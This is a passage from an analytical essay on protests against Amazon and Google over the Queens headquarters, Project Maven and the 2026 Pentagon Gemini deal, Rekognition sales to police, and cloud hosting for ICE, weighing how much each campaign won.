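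The evidence that opposition caused the withdrawal is stronger than in Berlin. Amazon named the opposition as its reason, and it went ahead with Virginia and a smaller site in Nashville, so it had not lost interest in expanding. It is harder to separate the protesters' contribution from what the politicians would have done without them. Cuomo, who wanted the deal, complained that opposing it was "great politically", which is some evidence of the protesters' influence because the unions and community groups had helped make it so.

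Most voters, however, supported Amazon's plans. Amazon put support among New Yorkers at 70 percent, a figure that probably came from a poll it had paid for. HarrisX's *New poll shows overwhelming support among New Yorkers and Queens residents* (2019), which describes that poll, reports 69 percent approval among city voters. Independent polls found smaller majorities. Quinnipiac University polled city voters in December 2018, and GlobeSt (2018) reported the results. Siena College Research Institute published one statewide poll shortly before Amazon withdrew, *Majority Support NYS Deal with Amazon* (2019), and another afterwards, *2/3 of Voters Say Amazon Cancelling Queens HQ Bad for NY* (2019). Quinnipiac University Poll also published a statewide poll after the withdrawal, *New York State Voters Support Amazon-Type Deals 2-1* (2019).

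| Date and voters | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018, city | Approve of the campus? | 57% | 26% |
| December 2018, city | Support the incentives? | 46% | 44% |
| February 2019, state | Approve of the deal? | 56% | 36% |
| March 2019, state | Support the deal if Amazon reconsiders? | 61% | 30% |
| March 2019, state | Were the jobs worth $3 billion? | 59% | 32% |

Most Queens voters also approved of the campus (about 60 percent in December), and the borough backed the incentives by 55 to 39 percent, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *Most New Yorkers Welcome Amazon But Are Split on Subsidies, Poll Suggests* (2018). Gianaris and a city councilman, Jimmy Van Bramer, replied that people liked the deal less as they learned more about it. Later polls don't support this claim. In Siena's February poll, city voters approved of the deal, incentives included, by 23 points.

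The fight also hurt the opponents politically. In Siena's March poll, 38 percent of state voters called Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose district included part of Queens, a villain in the affair, and 12 percent called her a hero. A minority had stopped a popular project because its allies were close to holding a veto.

### Was the deal worth $3 billion?

The $3 billion in incentives came to $120,000 for each of the 25,000 jobs. Supporters answered that the project was projected to bring in $27 billion in city and state taxes over 25 years, nine times the value of the incentives. De Blasio thought federal law should stop companies from playing cities off against each other. But until it did, he argued, according to Newsday's *Mayor defends Amazon deal at state lawmakers' hearing*, New York had a "real life choice to make". Much of the package was tax credits that Amazon could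 earn only by coming to New York, so canceling the deal did not free $3 billion for schools or subways.

The opponents' best reply was that Amazon would have grown in New York anyway, because it needed the city's workers. In December 2019, Amazon leased 335,000 square feet in Manhattan, without incentives, for more than 1,500 employees (AppleMagazine, *New Amazon Lease for NY Space Renews Debate Over Failed Deal*, 2019). The next year it bought the former Lord & Taylor department store on Fifth Avenue and announced more than 2,000 additional jobs (Fortune, 2021).

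Amazon kept adding office space in New York. GlobeSt (2025) reported two deals with the office company WeWork, for 304,000 and 472,000 square feet, and CoStar News (2025) reported a 15-year lease on another 330,000 near Bryant Park. If Amazon uses the density it planned in 2019, these three spaces hold about 5,000 people. Adding the 3,500 jobs from the first two buildings gives about 8,500, or a third of the number promised for Queens. This rough estimate leaves out a Fifth Avenue building that Amazon bought in May 2025, and it probably counts some existing staff who needed desks after Amazon ordered everyone back to the office five days a week.

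A third is a lot of growth without a subsidy, but it isn't enough to win the fiscal argument. Assuming the $27 billion projection was right, the incentives would have lost money only if at least about 89 percent of that revenue was coming anyway. To prove a loss, the opponents would have to show that other employers hired most of the people Amazon would have hired, or that 25,000 new workers would have cost the city billions in transit, schools and other services.

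The projection may have been too optimistic, however. In Virginia, where the project went ahead, Amazon opened the first phase in 2023 and has paused the second indefinitely. About 8,500 people work there, roughly the number estimated for Amazon's new space in Manhattan. Queens might well have received far fewer than 25,000 jobs, though New York would presumably then have paid less in incentives. The deal would probably still have made money for the city and state, but much less than nine dollars for every dollar they spent.

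Some opposition did not depend on this calculation. A person can think it unfair for a government to give billions to one of the world's richest companies even if the government gets more money back, and higher city tax revenue doesn't compensate a tenant in Queens whose rent goes up.

### What the companies lost by leaving

Amazon gave up more than Google did, since it lost the incentives and a large site across the river from Manhattan. But ABC30's *Amazon cancels plans to build headquarters in NYC* (2019) reported that the company would move the planned jobs to Northern Virginia and Nashville. Both companies lost much less by leaving one site than they would have by leaving the city, which made withdrawal a fairly easy concession to win.

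The outcome was good for New Yorkers who opposed the subsidy, because Amazon came back to Manhattan without it. They did not win the wider argument about corporate subsidies. Gianaris called for a national debate on the issue after Amazon's withdrawal, but Quinnipiac found in March that state voters favored tax breaks to attract companies by 62 to 29 percent.

The unions got less from the project's cancellation. The Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union was helping Amazon warehouse workers on Staten Island who wanted to organize. While Amazon needed approval for Queens, the union had an unusual chance to press the company on how it treated workers, and it lost that chance when the project ended. A union spokeswoman complained that Amazon had refused even to consider New Yorkers' concerns. The power to block a project is useful for changing a company's behavior mainly while the company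 still hopes to win approval.

Amazon has continued to threaten to leave. In December 2026, it threatened to move its New York City delivery operations as Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a bill to protect workers (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon threatens to move NYC delivery operations*). This may be harder to carry out than the withdrawal from Queens, because Amazon can move office jobs to Virginia but would still have to deliver packages to customers in New York.

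## The Google staff revolt over Project Maven and its later reversal

Under pressure from its own employees, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its Project Maven contract with the US Department of Defense. The employees had leverage that the people blocking tech buses lacked, because Google needed their work and they could see much of what went on inside the company. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025. In 2026 it signed a far broader military agreement despite a second staff protest.

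### How employees found out

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to help analyze drone footage. Google became a subcontractor in 2017. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that most employees learned of this only the following year, when a colleague wrote an unsanctioned post about it on the company's internal social network.

A smaller group of employees had known about Maven for months. The most detailed account of what they did is a partisan one, from an organizer who spoke to the writer Ben Tarnoff under the pseudonym Kim. Kim dates the first objections to around September 2017. Employees from several parts of Google, including its cloud and AI teams, complained to human resources, to the ethics compliance staff and to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. When this had no effect, they told the rest of the company. Greene replied that Maven was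 strictly for non-offensive purposes, and many employees openly disputed this.

Some employees feared that Google's software would eventually make drone strikes more lethal, and that Maven would lead to more military work. The argument that Google was helping "our" military also did little to persuade a workforce drawn from many countries. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of the project, told Kowitt that it felt like a betrayal, and she quit.

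### From a letter to refusals to work

The organizers next wrote an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract. By Kim's account, about a hundred people signed on the first night and a thousand within a day. At a company-wide meeting in March 2018, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked how she could make her objection count. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, answered that being able to ask the question was her voice. Kim thought the remark "really paid us dividends". Another 500 or 600 people signed that day and about 1,000 the next, and the total eventually reached nearly 5,000.

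Small groups then started their own projects. One kept a list of people who had resigned over Maven. Another made sure someone asked about Maven at every company-wide meeting, and a third mocked executives on Google's internal meme generator. Managers responded by holding three meetings, one each for the American, European and Asian offices, where employees criticized them for hours.

In April someone leaked the letter to The New York Times. The same month, the news site Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further work with the military, and part of Google's attempt to win JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract. Executives had described Maven as a one-off, and Kim thought the exposure of this and other misleading statements hurt them as much as anything the organizers did. Workers at Amazon, IBM and Microsoft joined in by signing a petition, and in May a group of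 academics published a letter of support. Its signers included Terry Winograd, who had been Google co-founder Larry Page's graduate adviser.

Most of this, including the letter, the questions and the memes, was the inside game. A few employees took direct action through "interview strikes", refusing to interview or recruit job candidates. Dozens resigned, which also withholds labor, but people who have left have no further work to refuse. The leaks are harder to classify. They were a form of direct action because they broke company rules and ended the secrecy without permission, but they were not civil disobedience because the leakers hid their identities.

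### What Google gave up

On June 1, 2018, Greene told employees that Google would not seek another Maven contract. The existing one could run until March 2019, so Google had not met the letter's demand to cancel it. The AI principles Google published that month ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. They still allowed some military work, and Pichai said Google would continue with projects in areas such as cybersecurity.

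Giving up the contract cost Google almost nothing. Executives had told employees it was worth $9 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $111 billion in 2017, or $9 million every 43 minutes. Kim says executives privately expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year, but even that was about 20 hours of revenue.

The future work was worth more. JEDI could have brought in up to $10 billion over ten years, or nearly 1 percent of Alphabet's revenue each year. Google dropped out of the bidding in October 2018, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. The protesters can therefore take only some of the credit.

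The disruption cost is harder to estimate. Dozens of resignations mattered little to a company with close to 100,000 employees, unless many more people were about to follow. Google's AI researchers would have been especially hard to replace. In the 2018 annual staff survey, 74 percent of respondents had confidence in Pichai and his team, down 18 percentage points from the year before, and Maven was one of several reasons for the drop.

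Pichai later played down the revolt. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said, explaining that he had listened to the people building AI. But some of those people were among the protesters. Staff pressure very probably caused the decision to stop. If executives expected Maven to grow and wanted JEDI as well, they had strong commercial reasons to continue, and no one has offered a better explanation for why they didn't.

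The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company that has long worked for the military, became a leading Maven contractor, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the program's software. Employees who did not want to work on drone targeting themselves had succeeded, but the protest had not kept AI out of it. Kim responded to the objection that someone else would build it by arguing that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others. Employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce did begin protesting against government contracts in 2018, though these companies were much slower to make concessions.

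### The walkout of November 2018

Google's employees soon protested again, after The Intercept revealed in August 2018 that the company was working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Several employees resigned over it, and by the end of the year Google had told the project's staff it was moving them to other work.

In late October, The New York Times reported that Google had paid an executive, Andy Rubin, $90 million when he left, despite finding a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. Rubin said the article contained many inaccuracies. Claire Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, suggested on an internal mailing list for women that they do something about it. She and others drew up demands in a shared document, and on November 1 about 20,000 employees in 50 cities walked out of their offices.

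The walkout was a far larger direct action than the interview strikes, involving roughly a fifth of the workforce, but it was brief and management did not resist it. Pichai endorsed it in advance, and the chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, took part. Some organizers resented this and asked why Porat did not use her position to grant the demands.

Their most important win was an end to forced arbitration, which had required employees to settle disputes with Google privately instead of in court. Google first made arbitration optional only in cases of sexual misconduct, then extended this to every employment dispute in February 2019. The second announcement came days before Tanuja Gupta, an employee campaigning on the issue, was due to appear with members of Congress to introduce a bill against the practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers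 into activists*. The walkout alone produced the narrower concession, and continued campaigning probably helped produce the broader one.

Google also let employees bring a colleague to meetings with human resources, but the colleague could attend only two such meetings a year and could not ask questions. It refused to put an employee representative on its board. A year after the walkout, Google still had not met most of the demands.

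Several organizers said Google punished them. Stapleton said that two months after the walkout, managers told her they would demote her, and later told her she should take medical leave although she was not ill. She wrote that Google reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google and had also opposed Maven, said she would have had to give up her AI ethics work to stay. About 200 employees in New York held a sit-in over retaliation on May 1, 2019, but Stapleton and Whittaker left within months. Google denied retaliating against anyone and said it often reassigned employees as its business changed.

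The protests did not visibly harm Alphabet's business. The company set records for quarterly revenue and profit in the year after the walkout, and by April 2019 it had added more than 18,000 employees in twelve months. Meanwhile, Google made protest harder to organize. New guidelines in August 2019 discouraged political discussion on internal channels, and moderators deleted some critical posts. Google said employees had asked for clearer rules.

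### The pledge disappears

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Google had adopted the principles on its own and could change them the same way, because it had not written them into any agreement with its employees.

Hassabis defended the change, arguing that AI companies needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the later Pentagon deal, called this a false choice in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), arguing that Google could supply the military for some purposes, such as missile defense, and refuse others. Google also had a commercial motive. Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* noted that the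 company had been steadily rebuilding its military business and competing with Amazon and Microsoft for defense contracts.

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

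In late April, Google amended an existing contract to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) put that contract at $200 million. The agreement says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google can't veto particular uses, and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock judged the terms weaker than those of OpenAI's Pentagon deal, which had caused a public backlash.

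Google had kept some limits. In February, after an internal ethics review, it had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Turner welcomed that decision but doubted that such a review could work under the new agreement, because the Pentagon would not have to tell Google how it was using Gemini.

Employees had tried to stop the deal. More than 560 of them published a letter to Pichai hours before the news broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The number soon passed 600, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and reached about 1,000 by early May. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

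### Why the second protest failed

| | Maven, 2018 | Gemini agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | $9 million | Part of a $200 million contract |
| Early signatures | About 2,500 in three days | About 600 when news of the deal broke |
| Later total | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,000 |
| From letter to decision | Two to three months | About a day |
| Known penalty for refusing | Loss of military business | That, and possible blacklisting |

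Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that employees had lost influence because layoffs had made them easier to intimidate and because Google had closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists after 2018. The closures mattered because the Maven organizers had used both the network and the lists to spread the news. A DeepMind researcher said that many employees in 2026 had not heard of the letter, or even of the deal.

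Yet large petitions were still possible. In July 2026, union leaders delivered one to Pichai with 4,500 signatures, asking for protection against layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). They may have had more time to collect names, and layoffs threaten employees directly. Fewer people at Google may also have objected to military work than in 2018, in which case reopening the old forums would not have been enough.

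Timing also hurt the protesters in 2026. In 2018 Google already held the contract and had to decide whether to renew it, which gave the campaign months to grow. In 2026 the company negotiated in secret, and most employees who heard about the agreement learned of it too late to prevent it.

The threat of layoffs is a weaker explanation in the case of senior AI researchers, since every rival wants to hire them. Turner based a campaign on this demand for their skills. He reasoned that Google could ignore the resignations of a hundred ordinary engineers but not those of ten star researchers, and perhaps not even a single resignation if it came from Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act, and spent vacation days writing a 25-page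 proposal for contract limits and a review body.

Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy employees. They never gave him an assessment. As far as outsiders know, no one of Dean's standing threatened to leave before Google signed, so Turner's theory may be right but was not tested.

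Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms. OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, covering classified networks. This made it easier to argue that refusing would change nothing, and left unhappy employees with fewer other employers to move to. But Google could have made much the same argument in 2018, when Amazon was openly working with the military.

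The bigger change was in what Google risked by refusing. In 2018 it risked only some military business. By April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon try to cut a competitor off from other customers. Turner had warned colleagues in a memo that Google was vulnerable to such pressure because of its many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it. Luders's model would predict that Google would resist, because the concession cost had risen sharply while the disruption cost had probably fallen.

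The penalties can't explain the whole reversal, though, because Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Google already wanted the military business. The threat of penalties also didn't make refusal impossible, since Anthropic had refused.

The 2018 revolt had one effect that lasted until 2026. A March 2026 New York Times article, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after protests. Dean's signature on the brief added to their worry that Google might back out again. Google signed about two months after OpenAI, and the officials' doubts may have contributed to the delay.

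### Resignations and a union vote

Staff opposition continued after the deal. In June, a Google director resigned over the military contracts, according to Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). In August, Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, and Dean left to found a startup with three colleagues. Dean has not publicly given the Pentagon deal as a reason. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that current and former employees blamed some of the laboratory's trouble on a fight over defense contracts, along with delayed models and the loss of prominent researchers. The dispute was therefore hurting Google to some degree, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the company's other problems, and Google kept the contract.

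Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, went further than most. She stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and vacation (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). She resigned in October and publicly criticized Google, although her employment agreement barred her for life from criticizing the company. Other staff challenged the clause, warning that it could also silence people worried about AI safety (IBTimes UK, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, 2026).

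In November a Google executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticized the company (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Google also said it would ease the terms for new hires. Liguori's defiance had helped win a real concession within weeks, but Google gave up little, since suing a former employee over her conscience would have embarrassed it anyway.

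DeepMind's London staff are now seeking union recognition, a commitment that Google could not simply delete from a website. In May they asked the company to recognize the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had backed the request, according to Fortune (2026), though Google pointed out that the workforce as a whole had not voted. By December an election was approaching that would decide whether the union could negotiate for about 1,200 people.

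The organizers want a collective agreement that lets employees refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology for automated killing. They argue that they have the leverage to get it because researchers are scarce and the laboratory has had no layoffs in years (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). The article appeared in The Worker Agency's newsletter and relies mainly on union supporters, so it may overstate the union's strength. According to the employees, Google holds that a union could negotiate over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts its members work on.

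## Campaigns against Amazon's face recognition and immigration contracts

Amazon employees also protested in June 2018, the month Google gave up Project Maven. They wanted Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police and to stop hosting Palantir, because US immigration officers used Palantir's software. Amazon agreed to neither demand. Two years later it paused police use of its face recognition, and has never announced an end to the pause. It kept the immigration work, and in 2026 it won a far larger contract from the Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement.

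### Selling Rekognition to the police

Amazon released Rekognition, a service that analyzes images and video, in late 2016 and soon began marketing it to police, according to MIT Technology Review. Customers rent it through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. Rekognition can label objects and scenes, but the dispute was mainly about a feature that compares one face with a database of others. The software scores each possible match, and the customer can set the minimum score that counts as a match. A business might use this feature to check visitors against their badge photos, and police can use it to search arrest photos for someone who appears on a store's camera.

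ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* describes marketing in which Amazon said that Rekognition could identify up to 100 people in one image and that the company expected "tracking people" to be a common use. Amazon also encouraged police to run body camera footage through the software.

The city of Orlando, Florida, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, became customers for Amazon's face recognition software in 2017. The sheriff's office had some 300,000 jail booking photos going back to 2001. It used the software up to 20 times a day, according to Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018). It paid Amazon $6 to $12 a month, which Privacy International's *Amazon provides low-cost automated facial recognition to US police* called essentially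 giving the tools away.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the details through public records requests and published them in May 2018. Meyer (2018) reported in *Amazon and Google Are Cultivating Quiet Ties With Police and Military* that the ACLU and 40 other groups demanded that Amazon stop letting governments use Rekognition. In June, the campaign took more than 150,000 petition signatures to Amazon's Seattle headquarters, along with a letter from nearly 70 organizations and another from a group of shareholders.

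The staff letter came the same week. Gray (2018), in *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*, reported that the letter asked Bezos to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement and to stop serving companies, such as Palantir, that worked with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). By October more than 450 employees had signed, according to Business Insider, and an anonymous organizer wrote that they had heard nothing back. That was about a tenth of the number who signed the Maven letter, although Amazon was much larger than Google. Amazon said publicly that customers had to obey the law. Matt Wood, who managed AI at AWS, argued that it would be wrong to ban a promising technology because somebody might misuse it.

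### The test on Congress

In July 2018 the ACLU tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, on the members of Congress. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the method. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it for each member's face, using Amazon's default settings, which counted any score of 80 percent or more as a match. The test cost $12.33, and the software matched 28 of the 535 members, or about 5 percent, with photos of other people.

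People of color made up 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches. Eleven members of color were falsely matched, when equal error rates would predict five or six. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2 percent of the time. The arrest photos may explain part of the gap. If many of them showed people of color, members of color had more similar-looking faces to be confused with.

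Amazon objected that an 80 percent threshold was good enough for recognizing everyday objects, but that it advised police to require at least 95 percent. The objection was reasonable because a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, so 5 percent is a poor estimate of the error rate at a careful police department. But Amazon itself had set the default at 80 percent and left police free to use it.

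Washington County's database was also 12 times as large as the ACLU's, and every added photo is another chance for a wrong match. If false matches rose in proportion, the same settings would produce about 0.6 per search, or roughly a dozen a day at the sheriff's busiest rate. A false match would still do harm only if an officer believed it, but Snow worried that even an unconfirmed match could bias an officer before an encounter.

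Researchers had meanwhile found that Rekognition was poor at identifying the gender of people with darker skin, a result that Amazon disputed. Identifying gender is a different task from matching faces, so the study did not measure how often police would identify the wrong person. But it added to the suspicion that the software worked worse for Black people, and that suspicion became much more damaging to Amazon in 2020.

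### Two weeks in June 2020

On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. Two days later, shareholders at Amazon's annual meeting rejected several proposals about Rekognition and other surveillance products, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

IBM told Congress on June 8 that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. On June 10 Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its face recognition software. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* described this as a reversal, since Amazon had long defended police use. The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was not selling face recognition to police and would not until there was a national law.

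Amazon said it hoped the one-year pause on police use of its facial recognition technology would "give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules." *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) noted that the company did not say why it was acting then. The ACLU's Nicole Ozer said it had taken Amazon two years to get to this point. Some other advocacy groups dismissed the pause as a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

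The protests over Floyd's murder almost certainly triggered Amazon's change of policy. Two years of petitions, letters and tests had not changed the policy, but it changed 16 days after the murder. Microsoft's statement came after Amazon's, so it can't have been a cause, and ID Tech Wire reported that Microsoft's policy was older than the protests. IBM's withdrawal may well have helped, because it left Amazon looking like the company that would still sell to the police and showed that a large firm could drop the business without much trouble.

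The effect of the ACLU's campaign is less certain. Floyd's death had nothing to do with face recognition, and an executive who wanted to respond to the protests could have chosen another gesture. Two years of bad publicity had made Rekognition an obvious thing to give up. But IBM gave up more than Amazon did without having faced a comparable campaign, so Amazon might have done something similar in 2020 even if the ACLU had never singled it out, although the ACLU's work had also made face recognition more controversial across the industry. The campaign probably made the pause more likely and determined which product it covered, but it did not cause the pause by itself.

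Congress also affected the timing. Democrats had put limits on federal use of face recognition into a police reform bill, including a ban on using it with body cameras. Amazon had been asking for federal rules, and a company can more easily help write those rules if it has paused its sales than if it is still defending its sales.

No rules had come by May 2021, when the one-year pause was nearly over, and Amazon extended it until further notice. It again gave no reason, according to Common Dreams (2021). Resuming sales would have required a new and unpopular decision, while continuing the pause required almost nothing. That explains the extension better than fear of the protests, which had largely died down by then. Amazon confirmed in January 2024 that the pause was still in place. If it has held since then, it has now lasted six and a half years, almost as long as Google's promise not to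 build AI for weapons. Congress still has no general law on face recognition. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that legislators were trying again with a bill requiring explicit congressional authorization for federal biometric systems.

### Who can still use it

The pause was narrower than most headlines suggested. Amazon's announcement exempted organizations, such as the charity Thorn, that use Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children. The announcement left unclear whether federal agencies counted as police. The Associated Press asked Amazon about this in June 2020 and got no answer, according to the report that Courthouse News carried.

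The question came up again in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. The project, called Tyr, analyzes images for nudity, weapons and explosives. S.T.O.P., an anti-surveillance group in New York, accused Amazon of breaking its own moratorium. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium. It told WinBuzzer, in *FBI Adopts Amazon Rekognition for Image Analysis in Project Tyr* (2024), that the moratorium applied to police departments that used the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. By that definition, the moratorium allows searching images for weapons, and it may not cover the FBI at all, since the FBI may not count as a police department. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether the FBI could also use Rekognition to compare faces.

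The pause does not cover foreign governments either. In November 2026 The Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to AWS early in the Gaza war to use Rekognition. AWS responded that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Amazon workers started a petition to end face recognition sales to Israel, and 248 had signed by November 20. In an interview with Saunders (2026), *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*, one organizer, Ahmed Shahrour, a software engineer whom Amazon had fired, cited the 2020 pause as a sign that the company gives way under pressure. But he also said Amazon had done nothing about three earlier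 staff petitions against its Israeli business, the largest with 1,700 signatures.

The pause also didn't stop American police from using face recognition, because they could buy it from other companies, as some already did. Police in Gresham, Oregon, had bought a similar product in April 2018, a month before the ACLU published its documents. When Amazon extended the pause, the ACLU (2021) said that the threats from police face recognition were the same as a year earlier, and that the technology had already led to false arrests. Some cities have banned police from using it. Unlike one supplier's pause, a ban stops police in those cities from switching to another supplier.

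### Hosting for ICE and Palantir

The second half of the 2018 staff letter concerned Amazon's much less visible business of hosting Palantir's software for ICE. In 2014 Palantir built ICE a system called Investigative Case Management (ICM), which stores case files and lets agents search other agencies' records. In 2018 Palantir was moving the system to AWS and paying Amazon about $600,000 a month to use its servers, according to research that MIT Technology Review described.

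Mijente, a Latino organizing group, commissioned the report containing that research with two immigrant rights organizations, and the three groups used it to promote a campaign called No Tech for ICE. Mijente had already been pressing Amazon to drop Palantir (Latino Rebels, 2018), and the campaign now argued that Amazon's own role in deportations was larger than the public knew. In August 2019, workers at Whole Foods, the grocery chain Amazon owns, joined the call for Amazon to break with both ICE and Palantir, according to Statt's *Whole Foods employees demand Amazon break all ties with ICE and Palantir*.

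Some opponents of the ICE work went beyond petitions. That same month, Jewish activists held a sit-in at an Amazon bookstore in Manhattan, and police arrested dozens of them. In September, police made more arrests at a sit-in at an Amazon office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. These protests were direct action in the full sense, and probably the most confrontational Amazon had faced over its government contracts. They did not close a data center or interrupt any service to ICE. Losing an afternoon's sales at one bookstore would have been negligible for a company of Amazon's size, so the harm to Amazon was almost entirely bad publicity.

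Amazon made no known concession. The 2020 pause did not mention hosting, and a slide presentation from July 2023 showed that ICM was still running on AWS, with about 10,000 users. Amazon also hosted ICE Cloud, which holds the agency's data warehouse and its system for sharing information with other police. These details come from Haskins's March 2026 WIRED investigation, *All the Ways Big Tech Fuels ICE and CBP*. Haskins also found that since the start of 2023 ICE had paid at least $51 million for Amazon products, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) at least $158 million. Both agencies usually bought through resellers.

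The protests revived in January 2026, after federal immigration agents killed two people in Minneapolis, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. More than 450 tech workers, some of them from Amazon, signed a letter asking their chief executives to cancel all contracts with ICE, according to LeadDev. In February, Amazon workers and local groups rallied outside the company's Seattle headquarters. They won no concessions on AWS or Palantir, but FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Amazon workers rally to cut company ties with ICE* reported that they celebrated a decision by Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to end a partnership with the surveillance firm Flock.

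Later in 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and CBP, awarded AWS a cloud contract worth nearly $2.6 billion. FedScoop's *AWS secures $2.6B DHS-wide cloud project* reported that the contract runs for one year, with options for up to four more. It serves the whole department, including agencies that handle airport security and disaster relief, and the department may spend less than the full amount because it orders services as it needs them. Still, Amazon had agreed to provide much more infrastructure for immigration enforcement than it did when employees asked it to stop eight years earlier.

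Palantir has not retreated either. ICE has paid it about $121.9 million since 2023, and beSpacific's *Report sheds light on ICE's booming arsenal of hi-tech surveillance tools* attributes much of the record growth in immigration surveillance spending to huge new Palantir contracts. Selling data tools to governments is central to Palantir's business, whereas hosting is a side business for Amazon. Protesters who target Palantir, as nurses did when they marched on the company in San Francisco, are therefore asking for a much larger concession than those who ask Amazon to stop hosting it.

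### Why Amazon gave up one and not the other

The police paid Amazon remarkably little for Rekognition compared with what immigration enforcement paid for its cloud.

| Work | Approximate monthly payment |
|---|---|
| Rekognition for Washington County, 2018 | $6 to $12 |
| Hosting ICM for Palantir, 2018 | $600,000 |
| Amazon products for ICE and CBP, 2023 to early 2026 | At least $5.5 million |
| Homeland Security cloud contract, if fully used over five years | $43 million |

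If a thousand police departments had each paid $12 a month, Amazon would have earned $144,000 a year, about what Palantir paid Amazon for one week of hosting. Amazon surely hoped that police would spend more once they used Rekognition on body cameras and live video. But the product was young, so pausing sales to police cost Amazon little, and it could still sell Rekognition to everyone else. In Luders's terms, the concession cost was low, and the cost of refusing rose sharply for a few weeks in June 2020.

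Dropping ICE would also have put other business at risk, because the military and many other federal agencies buy cloud services and would have had reason to worry about a supplier that canceled one agency's contract over ethics. Bezos had said in October 2018, in remarks quoted by Packt Hub, that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. The government was also the customer in the immigration dispute, whereas in the face recognition dispute some members of Congress were threatening to restrict the product.

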